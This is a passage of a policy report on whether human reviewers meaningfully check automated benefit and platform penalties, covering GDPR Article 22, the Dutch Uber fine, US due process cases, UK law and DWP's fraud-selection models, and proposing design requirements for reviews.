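In guidelines from 2017, European regulators tried to define real human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. An official who approves a batch of debts without opening the files fails this test.

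Automation bias is harder to fit into the legal category of solely automated decisions. An official who normally reads the files and sometimes rejects a flag may still approve a wrong debt because they trust the software too much. A court would probably treat that as a bad human decision, so the claimant could appeal against the debt but would struggle to show that it was solely automated.

### Symbolic involvement

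In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a review by Uber's staff was real. Several drivers had sued the company because it closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

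The ruling effectively made Uber prove that its review was genuine. That is sensible, because a driver can't see how long an employee spent on a file or what was on the screen. The court also considered whether anyone had spoken to the drivers, which fits the evidence from Michigan and Australia, where contact with claimants turned up facts missing from the records. But the ruling did not set a minimum time per case or require a conversation every time, so a company with better records of a similar review might win.

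### Exceptions to the rule

Article 22 permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards can come after the penalty has taken effect.

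The third exception, for decisions authorised by law, matters most for public agencies. That law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Germany's administrative procedure law allows fully automated decisions where legislation permits them and an official would have no discretion or room for judgment. The Netherlands exempts some decisions necessary for a public task, as long as they do not involve profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

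Under the German rule, software could issue a fixed penalty for filing a form late, but it could not decide whether someone had a good excuse if the law left that to an official's discretion. This distinction is useful, but a rule that leaves no room for judgment will still produce a false debt if the agency has the wrong date.

### The €825 million Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. This was the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

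The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on a case about Uber and describes the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to track drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. It also deactivated drivers with low ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. The Dutch authority treated all of these deactivations as automated decisions because no human had intervened at any point.

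The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive, which made the effects significant enough for Article 22. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, argued that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being." This means a right to complain afterwards would not have made these deactivations lawful. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

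The Dutch authority treated Uber's temporary fraud suspensions as decisions with significant effects, although Uber told Sterling that they were usually brief. This finding has the widest implications for automatic penalties, because agencies often describe a suspension as a precaution while they check the facts, as California did when it froze benefit claims. If the courts agree with the authority, an EU agency could not avoid Article 22 merely by calling a stopped payment temporary.

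Uber disputes the finding on permanent deactivations. It told Sterling that it had never automated them and that it did not permanently deactivate drivers suspected of fraud without human review. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports the weaker claim that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which could mean that it once did. Sterling's version is probably the better guide to Uber's position, because DutchNews was relying on what Uber had told Reuters, Sterling's news agency.

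Even if Uber proves that employees took part in the permanent deactivations, it may have to show that they did more than approve the software's output. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that this could be hard to prove without good records. Uber's denial does not cover the temporary deactivations, so winning on the permanent ones would not necessarily overturn the whole decision.

Uber has a better argument about the size of the fine. It told Sterling that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but that figure is misleading because the fine covers five calendar years and also includes the fraud suspensions. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land puts the fine at 1.85 percent of turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4 percent.

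Uber has appealed, arguing that the authority examined old policies, according to Paganini (2026) in *When the Algorithm Fires You*. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Large GDPR fines often change on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged by companies. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

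The Dutch authority also drafted a more detailed definition of human intervention in 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft would require reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. The second requirement comes closer to addressing automation bias than the 2017 guidelines do, since a reviewer who never overrules the software would fail it. But checking whether an override was warranted requires knowing which flags were wrong.

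### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The proposal would have replaced the ban with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let an organisation automate a decision even if a person could have made it. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) as a move away from the general ban.

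Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have rejected much of the idea. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring. The Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes a second text, from April, as keeping the prohibition with limited exemptions.

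The April text did make one concession to companies, which is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Uber, for example, could have asked staff to look at drivers' ratings before deactivating anyone. That makes it hard to argue that automation was necessary, but under the April text it would not defeat the argument on its own. Drivers would keep their right to human intervention, but it could come after they had lost their income. Benefits agencies would be less affected because they usually rely on legislation rather than a contract.

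The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two can negotiate, and should do so in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a final text.

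### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output too much, which the article calls automation bias. A separate provision requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

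These requirements are better than a bare instruction to keep a human involved, but awareness alone may not achieve much. In Skitka's experiments, telling students to verify every instruction made no difference, and teaching them about automation bias helped only partly. Article 14 does not generally require the overseer to examine each case before a penalty takes effect, so an agency might try to comply by monitoring the system as a whole.

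The Act has a larger gap, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Michigan's logic trees and Australia's income averaging, used in two of the most damaging schemes, would therefore probably have fallen outside the Act, however little human review they had. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. An amendment adopted in July 2026 moved the start date for benefit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). For high-risk systems covered by product safety law, the start date is 2 August 2028.

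### The United States: notice and a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive people of property without due process, so courts first consider what the government is taking away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this protection to welfare benefits.

New York City already had human review when that case began. A caseworker discussed the problem with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before the city stopped the payments. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the case and could send a written statement. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped.

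The court held that this was not enough. Before stopping welfare payments, the city had to explain its reasons and let the recipient speak to the decision-maker and question any opposing witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial and state the evidence for the decision. The court thought written statements were a poor substitute because many recipients could not write effectively, and that someone without money for food could not easily wait for a later hearing.

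*Goldberg* therefore goes further than the European test in one respect, because it requires that the flagged person have a chance to answer. An official might satisfy Article 22 by carefully reading the person's file, without ever hearing from them.

Six years later, the court limited this protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials considered medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. They had told him their reasons and let him respond in writing. The court decided that he was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped, and set out three things to weigh:

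- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
- the cost and other burdens of that safeguard for the government

The court thought medical reports were more reliable than the evidence in many welfare cases, which involved disputed facts and questions of credibility. It also noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. This second point is open to criticism, since many people who can't work have little else to live on.

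The three factors work well for judging automated flags because agencies can often measure them. In California's freeze, people without work lost their income, most of the flags were wrong, and a month's notice would have taken little staff time, so the case for notice before the freeze seems strong. If almost every flag were right and each hearing took a day, the agency might have the stronger case.

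Choosing the right error rate is difficult in court. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted. The court observed that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. It was right about those two figures, because neither included errors that nobody appealed.

Neither ruling requires a person to check every flag before the agency sends a notice. Both concerned benefits that people were still receiving, whereas the four remaining Michigan claimants had old debts. The Constitution restricts governments, so an American driver can't use these cases against a private company that closes their account.

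### Verifying a data match

In 1988, Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which covers certain data matches involving federal records. An agency generally can't reduce, suspend or end someone's federal benefits because of such a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them a chance to contest it. The person has 30 days to do so unless another law or regulation sets a different period.

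Where relevant, the agency must confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when they had it. The timing would decide the case of the woman who worked half a quarter and then claimed unemployment benefit, and dividing her wages evenly over the quarter would not show when she had the income.

This is one of the more useful legal tests because it specifies what the agency must find out. It would also help a reviewer with automation bias, who would have to obtain a fact rather than judge whether the software seemed right. But the Act does not expressly require a person to verify the information. It also lets an agency's data integrity board waive verification for some information about benefit payments if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate.

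The U.S. Department of Labor's 2015 guidance to state unemployment agencies requires that any finding of fraud be made by staff, but it lets software issue some non-fraud overpayment findings. People therefore have more protection against an accusation of dishonesty than against a debt, though a debt may be just as hard to pay when no fraud is alleged.

California has adopted a more detailed definition of human involvement for private companies, in rules that apply from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The rules cover decisions about work, including some by companies that use independent contractors, but not decisions by state benefits agencies.

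### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Organisations can now make most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, and these rules could cover decisions about many disability benefits.

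The Act does not fully define "meaningful." It requires organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations about which kinds of human involvement count. A future government could therefore make the test stricter or more lenient without a new Act.

The data protection regulator's guidance on AI, written before the change, is more specific. It says reviewers must weigh the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. It also warns that a decision that formally involves a person may become solely automated because of automation bias or because nobody can interpret the system. None of the other rules acknowledges as clearly that a reviewer with full authority may still contribute nothing to the decision.

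However, the classification now makes less difference to the person affected. If a British agency's reviewers are merely nominal, the agency must offer the safeguards for automated decisions, but it can provide them all after the penalty. HMRC's first full Child Benefit rollout took place under the old law. If it happened today and a court decided that the staff's involvement was not meaningful, HMRC could point out that parents could send evidence and ask staff to restore their payments, although they would have gone without the money in the meantime.

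*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a note by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, advises companies to keep a human available for people who think the result is unfair. It adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in the UK. This is reasonable advice on the new British law, but it describes review after the decision, which would not have satisfied Verdier. Such review also depends on people asking for it, and in a survey by the Dutch authority, cited by PPC Land, almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in.

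British claimants may get better protection from the older principle that public bodies must act fairly. The High Court applied it in *Roberts* in January 2025, in a case about Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people with low incomes. Landlords can ask the Department for Work and Pensions to deduct rent arrears from a tenant's benefit. The court held that the department had acted unlawfully by approving such deductions without first giving the tenant a chance to comment.

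A tenant might dispute the amount or be withholding rent because the landlord has not done repairs. The landlord's request might not mention either, so an official who read it carefully and approved it could make the same mistake as a computer. The ruling requires the department to hear the tenant before it takes the money, whether an official or a computer makes the decision. The department could still reject the tenant's explanation for a bad reason.

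### New Zealand and South Africa

A 2026 bill in New Zealand would allow automated decisions on benefits. There is a good case for automating approvals if software can confirm that someone qualifies, because requiring an official's review delays the money and wastes staff time. But a mistaken decision to stop a benefit or demand repayment takes money away from someone who may depend on it, so a law that also permits these decisions needs separate safeguards for them.

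South Africa's High Court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2025, in a case about the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays 370 rand a month to adults with almost no income. The social security agency compared applicants' details with government databases and checked the deposits into their bank accounts. It rejected people whose deposits exceeded the income limit of 624 rand a month.

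A bank record can't show why someone received money. If an aunt sends 700 rand to repay a loan or to buy a child school shoes, the recipient appears to have too much income that month. The campaign groups that brought the case argued that such checks excluded many people who qualified. They also challenged the requirement to apply online and a rule against submitting new evidence on appeal. The court found the restrictions unconstitutional, and the government has appealed.

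A right to human review can do very little if the rules bar new evidence. An official who hears an appeal but can consider only the original bank record cannot learn about the loan or the shoes. Even with full authority to reverse the decision, the official might have no lawful basis for doing so.

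## Design requirements for a review that can change the outcome

To correct a wrong flag, a reviewer needs more than the authority to reverse a decision, which the South African appeal officials had. The reviewer also needs the relevant facts, and enough time to weigh them, before payments stop.

The cases and experiments support nine requirements for a review that can change the outcome. Nobody seems to have tested all nine together. Much of the evidence comes from schemes that lacked one or more of them and went wrong, so it shows the harm of leaving requirements out more clearly than how much each one would help on its own.

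### Before the penalty takes effect

The review has to come before the penalty. HMRC's scheme is strong evidence for this, because 5,327 people lost payments that an earlier payroll check would have protected. Green also objects that a review on appeal puts the burden on the person the agency has harmed.

The agency also has to tell people what it suspects and give them time to reply. The evidence for this is nearly as strong, since contact with claimants turned up decisive facts in both Michigan and Australia. None of the studies compared deadlines, so it is harder to say how long claimants should have. A sensible deadline depends on what the agency asks for, since a claimant can photograph a passport in a minute but may need weeks to get old payslips from a former employer.

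Some people will never see the letter. If the agency treats their silence as proof against them, the letter doesn't protect them, so the reviewer should try phoning them or contacting their employer before deciding. Someone also has to read the replies in time, which California's benefits department failed to do for many claimants.

The reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the flag and could prove it wrong. If the software used a yearly wage total, checking that total again adds nothing, but a payslip for the week in question may settle it. This requirement is also well supported, since most of the wrong findings that got past Michigan's staff relied on averaged wages. The evidence also has to suit the circumstances of the person under suspicion. HMRC's payroll records, for example, could clear an employee but not a parent at home with a baby.

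### The reviewer's working conditions

There is little direct evidence on how much time reviewers need. None of the experiments with people varied only the time available. Baltimore's police had perhaps 24 seconds per speeding ticket and approved one for a stationary car, but lack of time may not have been the only reason. The time needed also depends on the task. An official in Queensland can see within seconds whether a driver is holding a phone, while a caseworker who needs an employer's records may have to keep a file open for days. An agency could time careful reviewers on a sample of real flags, then hire enough staff to give each flag that much time or send reviewers fewer flags.

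Reviewers need the authority to reject a flag, and their managers and software have to let them use it. The case evidence for this is strong. Some managers undermined that authority in Poland's employment offices, and software undermined it in Australia's jobseeker cancellations.

The evidence on training is more mixed. HMRC taught temporary staff a usable payroll check within a few weeks, so it seems possible to train people to find a particular fact. General training about automation bias helped only partly in Skitka's flight simulator study.

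Agencies should ask reviewers for a reason when they approve a flag as well as when they reject one. Green discusses rules that require reasons only for overrides. Under such a rule, a tired reviewer can avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the software. Asking in both cases removes that incentive, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. Pilots in Mosier's research "remembered" warning signs that were not there, so reviewers may sincerely give false reasons. A caseworker can also paste the same sentence into every file. The form should therefore ask for a specific fact and its source, such as the employer's pay record for a given week, so that a colleague can check it.

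Reviewers should also reach a provisional judgment before they see the flag. The evidence for this is promising but thin, because the main direct comparison comes from a simulation without human participants. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) goes further in a scheme that checks requests for advances, which new Universal Credit claimants can get before their first regular payment. DWP's *UC Advances Model Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that staff receive requests that a model rates as high-risk mixed with a random selection of others. They see no risk rating, and nobody tells them that a model made the referral.

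This is a good design because staff can't defer to a score they don't know about. They still know that someone wants the request checked, and if only one request in 50 were chosen at random, they would soon learn to expect fraud. The method is harder to use where the flag contains the only relevant fact, such as a flight record. In that case the agency could show reviewers the record without telling them that the software flagged the claimant as suspicious.

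### Testing the reviewers and stopping the system

Even good reviewers make mistakes, and an agency needs to know how many. It can put test cases with known answers into the queue, including some with wrong flags, and count how many of the wrong flags reviewers reject. Gosciak and colleagues used much the same method to measure how caseworkers responded to a chatbot's wrong suggestions. The test cases should be fictional or already settled, so that a missed error doesn't harm a real person. They should also look like ordinary cases, because people may work more carefully when they know someone is assessing them.

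Test cases measure the reviewers, but not the share of real penalties that are wrong. To find that share, the agency needs experienced staff to reinvestigate a random sample of approved flags without seeing the first decision. It should do the same with cleared flags to find out how much fraud the reviewers miss. No trial shows that sampling improves a penalty scheme, but a sample of 200 will usually estimate the error rate to within seven percentage points if about half the penalties are wrong.

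The last requirement is that the agency decide before launch what result will stop the system and who has the power to stop it. Suppose an agency will tolerate 10 percent wrong penalties and stops the system if it finds more than 30 wrong ones in a random sample of 200. This rule would stop a system with exactly 10 percent wrong penalties only about once in 100 samples, but it would stop one with 20 percent about 19 times in 20.

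The evidence for a stopping rule comes from Michigan and HMRC, which both carried on after problems started to appear. The rule should use a sample that staff have investigated in full. HMRC's early results were misleading because it closed the cases of eligible people first.

### What a good reviewer can do with poor flags

In the hypothetical agency with 100,000 claimants, the software produced 6,700 flags, of which 4,900 were wrong. Suppose reviewers spend 15 minutes on each case, catch 60 percent of the wrong flags and mistakenly clear 5 percent of the right ones. Catching 60 percent would make them slightly better at resisting wrong advice than the students whom Skitka taught about automation bias.

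The reviewers would clear 2,940 innocent people and 90 ineligible people, leaving 1,960 wrong penalties and 1,710 correct ones. So 53 percent of the remaining penalties would still be wrong, down from 73 percent without review. The work would take 1,675 hours, or about a year for one full-time employee. At 24 seconds a case it would take only 45 hours, so an understaffed agency would be under pressure to hurry.

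The agency could have a second reviewer check every flag that the first one approves, or it could improve the software. In the last column of the table, the software flags 1 percent of eligible claimants instead of 5 percent, but finds only 70 percent of ineligible ones instead of 90 percent.

| | No review | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Better flags, one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6,700 | 6,700 | 6,700 | 2,380 |
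| Wrong penalties | 4,900 | 1,960 | 784 | 392 |
| Right penalties | 1,800 | 1,710 | about 1,625 | 1,330 |
| Share of penalties that are wrong | 73% | 53% | 33% | 23% |
| Hours of review | 0 | 1,675 | about 2,590 | 595 |

The result for two reviewers is optimistic because it assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. But two people who read the same incomplete file will often miss the same thing.

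Better flags do more good for much less work, though 380 more ineligible people escape a penalty than with one reviewer and the original software. Even then, almost a quarter of the penalties are wrong. If the reviewers also contacted claimants and employers, and so caught 90 percent of the wrong flags, that share would fall to about 7 percent, assuming they still cleared only 5 percent of the correct flags. With the original flags, reviewers this accurate would still leave 22 percent of the penalties wrong. Review can't make up for poor flags, so an agency that rejects nearly half of its flags should fix the software.

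### Does requiring review make things worse?

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies follow them. He argues that they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person supposedly oversees each decision. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the system they chose, and the blame shifts to frontline staff.

DWP's defence of its advances model gives this argument some support. In February 2024 the department found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in the cases the model selected, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. It had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, partly because a human always made the decision. The following year, DWP called human decisions "the ultimate safeguard." But even staff who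 judge every request correctly can't undo the delay and scrutiny the model has already caused for the wrong people. DWP also decided to retrain the model rather than rely on staff alone.

Green would put more of the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and produce evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this system, HMRC would have needed evidence that its staff could recognise a wrong match before it launched its first full rollout. A promise that staff would suspend each payment by hand would not have been enough.

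Public review depends on what the public gets to see. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, focusing on its entry for software that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. They worked with eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. The group identified hazards not visible from the register alone, including that people could be wrongly denied benefits or be unable to contest a decision.

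Eight people and one city are a small basis for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that publishing a description of the software is not enough. Reviewers would need to know how the office works and hear from people who deal with its mistakes. They would also need a way to check what the agency tells them, as the Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt shows.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that American agencies have a legal duty to find out whether a person or an automated system is more likely to wrongly take away someone's benefits. Human decisions don't guarantee accuracy. In 2023, state agencies made nearly half of their food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. If software made fewer mistakes, insisting on human decisions would hurt the people they were supposed to protect.

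Both proposals call for evidence that oversight works, but a low error rate would not necessarily satisfy Green, who also wants the public to decide whether an algorithm belongs in the decision. Ho and colleagues would give agencies more room to experiment, but their approach needs a reliable way to tell which decisions were wrong, which most of the failed schemes lacked.

Whether a review requirement helps also depends on what the agency would do without it. If the hypothetical agency would have penalised everyone its software flagged, its reviewers spare 2,940 innocent people. If it would have dropped the scheme for lack of a human safeguard, its reviewers make 1,960 wrong penalties possible. Michigan and Australia went ahead without review, which suggests that some agencies would run such a scheme without a human safeguard. In those places, even a mediocre reviewer with authority to reject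 the agency's own calculation would probably have helped.

Green accepts that evidence has not yet settled how far better design could improve human oversight. In the Colorado child protection trial, teams with access to a score probably made better decisions, which is encouraging. But they were choosing whom to visit, and nobody has run a similar trial on decisions about whom to penalise.

### When an agency can reasonably act first

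Waiting for a review does the most harm in a crisis. During the pandemic, some US states received up to 33 times their normal number of unemployment claims, according to Ho and colleagues. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money. Reviewing every suspicious claim would have taken staff away from processing honest claims, while organised fraudsters could collect several payments and disappear.

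Software is also more consistent than a large group of officials, since it applies the same rule every time. Staff with bad instructions can be consistently wrong too. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise UK public spending, describes in *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* how flawed guidance led DWP to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid. DWP expects to spend about two years reviewing 200,000 cases to find them all. If software had made the decisions and recorded each step, finding these carers might have been quicker.

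Penalizing people before a review does more good than harm only if (1 − *q*) × *L* is greater than *q* × *H*. Here *q* is the share of flags that are wrong, *H* is the harm to an innocent person from acting at once instead of after a review, and *L* is the loss that acting at once prevents when the person is guilty.

In the 100,000-claimant example, 73 percent of the flags are wrong, so *L* would have to be at least 2.7 times *H*. If only 5 percent were wrong, *L* would have to exceed only about a nineteenth of *H*. Agencies tend to overstate *L* by counting the whole fraud, when they should count only what the person would receive during the review, minus what the agency could later recover. *H* is hard to express in money, because a missed rent payment can cost someone far more than the sum withheld.

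So an agency has a reasonable case for acting first if it meets the following conditions:

- The facts require no judgment, and the agency holds reliable evidence of them.
- Regular random checks find that very few of the penalties are wrong.
- The person can easily spare the money, and the agency can return it quickly.
- An objection stops collection immediately, without any risk of a higher charge.
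- If the agency finds a fault, it refunds everyone affected, including people who never complained.

A small fine for an expired parking permit might qualify, if the agency has a reliable record of the permit and the driver can pause the fine with one phone call. But people are most likely to pay a fine without arguing when it is small, so errors in a scheme that relies on small, reversible fines will produce few complaints. Such a scheme needs random checks more than others do.

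To prevent fraud, an agency can often delay a new payment briefly while a person reviews it, and it rarely needs to stop a payment that someone already lives on. DWP does this with advances. Software can approve a request automatically, but only a member of staff can decline one that the model has flagged. Flagged requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. That delay seems reasonable, though the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were.

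The benefit was also modest. Over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged as high-risk, which directly saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per request. DWP told MPs that its improved controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud, which may be true but doesn't show how much the model contributed.

### The 2026 test of a model for Universal Credit reviews

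DWP is now testing another model, which helps choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, where staff re-check whether payments are correct. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promises that the model will only help select cases and that a member of staff will always make the decision. It credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion so far.

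In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share of the referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The minister gave none of these figures, but said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This can be true even if a model selects people for a Targeted Case Review, because these reviews check for mistakes as well as fraud, though the difference may matter little to the claimant.

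The Polish-language news article *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów* (Polish Express) reports that people under review have 14 days to send evidence and can lose their benefit if they don't. Some have to look for documents that are years old. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that there were significant questions about whether the process could remain fair. The interviews can't establish how common the problems are, but DWP's records could.

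DWP's assurance is about who makes the final decision. It doesn't settle whether staff can recognise a wrong selection, or what they do when a claimant fails to reply. If the normal response to silence is to stop the payment, the human decision may add very little, as in HMRC's first full rollout. The following data would help to test the assurance:

| Data from the test | What they would help to establish |
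|---|---|
| Errors found in claims selected by the model and in a random sample | Whether the model is better than chance |
| Claims stopped because nobody replied, and how many DWP later restored | Whether staff judged the case or applied a deadline |
| Time spent per case, and how often staff contacted the claimant or an employer | Whether staff could have found contrary evidence |
| Results of test cases and of repeat investigations of a random sample | How many errors staff catch, and how many they make |
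| Days without money for people whose claims were correct | What wrong selections cost claimants |
| All of these results by age, disability and nationality | Whether errors fall more heavily on some groups |

The random sample is essential. In 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly pointed out that targeted reviews were finding errors in 30 percent of claims, the same rate as random sampling (Tech Monitor, *DWP's fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*). The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, now puts the figure for Targeted Case Reviews at 21 percent, so about four in five people reviewed were paid correctly. DWP can tell whether the new model improves on this only if it also reviews some claims at random during the same period.

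DWP describes its advances model as around three times more effective than random selection, but it should also publish the percentages behind that ratio. If random checks found fraud in 2 percent of requests, 94 percent of the model's flags would be wrong, compared with 40 percent if random checks found fraud in 20 percent.

The new test should avoid a weakness in DWP's fairness test for the advances model, which treats staff decisions as correct. DWP compares how often the model flags each group with how often staff then decide that the flagged requests are fraudulent. If both rates are higher for one group, it takes this as a sign that the model is working. But if staff share the model's mistake, for instance by being too suspicious of young claimants, the test will wrongly suggest that the model is working. Repeat investigations by people who don't know the first result would help distinguish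 a real difference from a shared error.

Even with this weakness, the test found problems. The model flagged people from outside the UK more often than UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to reject their requests. The model also flagged some age groups more often, although its flags for them were less likely to be right. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could examine, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. DWP would need to collect better data during the new test to say much about disability or ethnicity.

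MPs on the Public Accounts Committee have already recommended that DWP report how its models delay or reduce legitimate claims, how many people this affects and whether it affects particular groups, according to PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims*. These figures matter more now because DWP has new powers, in some cases, to recover debts directly from bank accounts without a court order. A wrong finding in a review could therefore lead DWP to take someone's money before a judge has seen the case.

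DWP probably has the means to do careful reviews. The Administrative Fairness Lab estimates that DWP re-checks more than a million Universal Credit decisions a year. At two hours each, a million reviews would take about 1,200 full-time staff, and the government has funded up to 3,000 more people for counter-fraud work. But it has promised £14.6 billion in savings from tackling fraud, error and debt by 2030–31. A savings target can pressure staff to finish cases quickly or find overpayments, so the time they spend on each case needs checking both before and during the test.

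Dame Sarah Healey, the most senior official at DWP, has said the department will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. To turn this into a stopping rule, DWP needs to set a numerical threshold and a date. It could, for example, commit to ending the test if the model did no better than random selection after 5,000 reviews, or if repeat investigations found that more than a set share of the payments that staff stopped should have continued.

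The department argues that some of the model's criteria must stay secret so that fraudsters can't work around them. This is a fair reason not to publish them, but it doesn't prevent an independent check. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited DWP to examine confidential information about the advances model. It was satisfied that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). The model may still flag more people from outside the UK because of another characteristic they are more likely to have. An outside inspector of the new test would therefore need to see a random sample of case files as well as the list of criteria.
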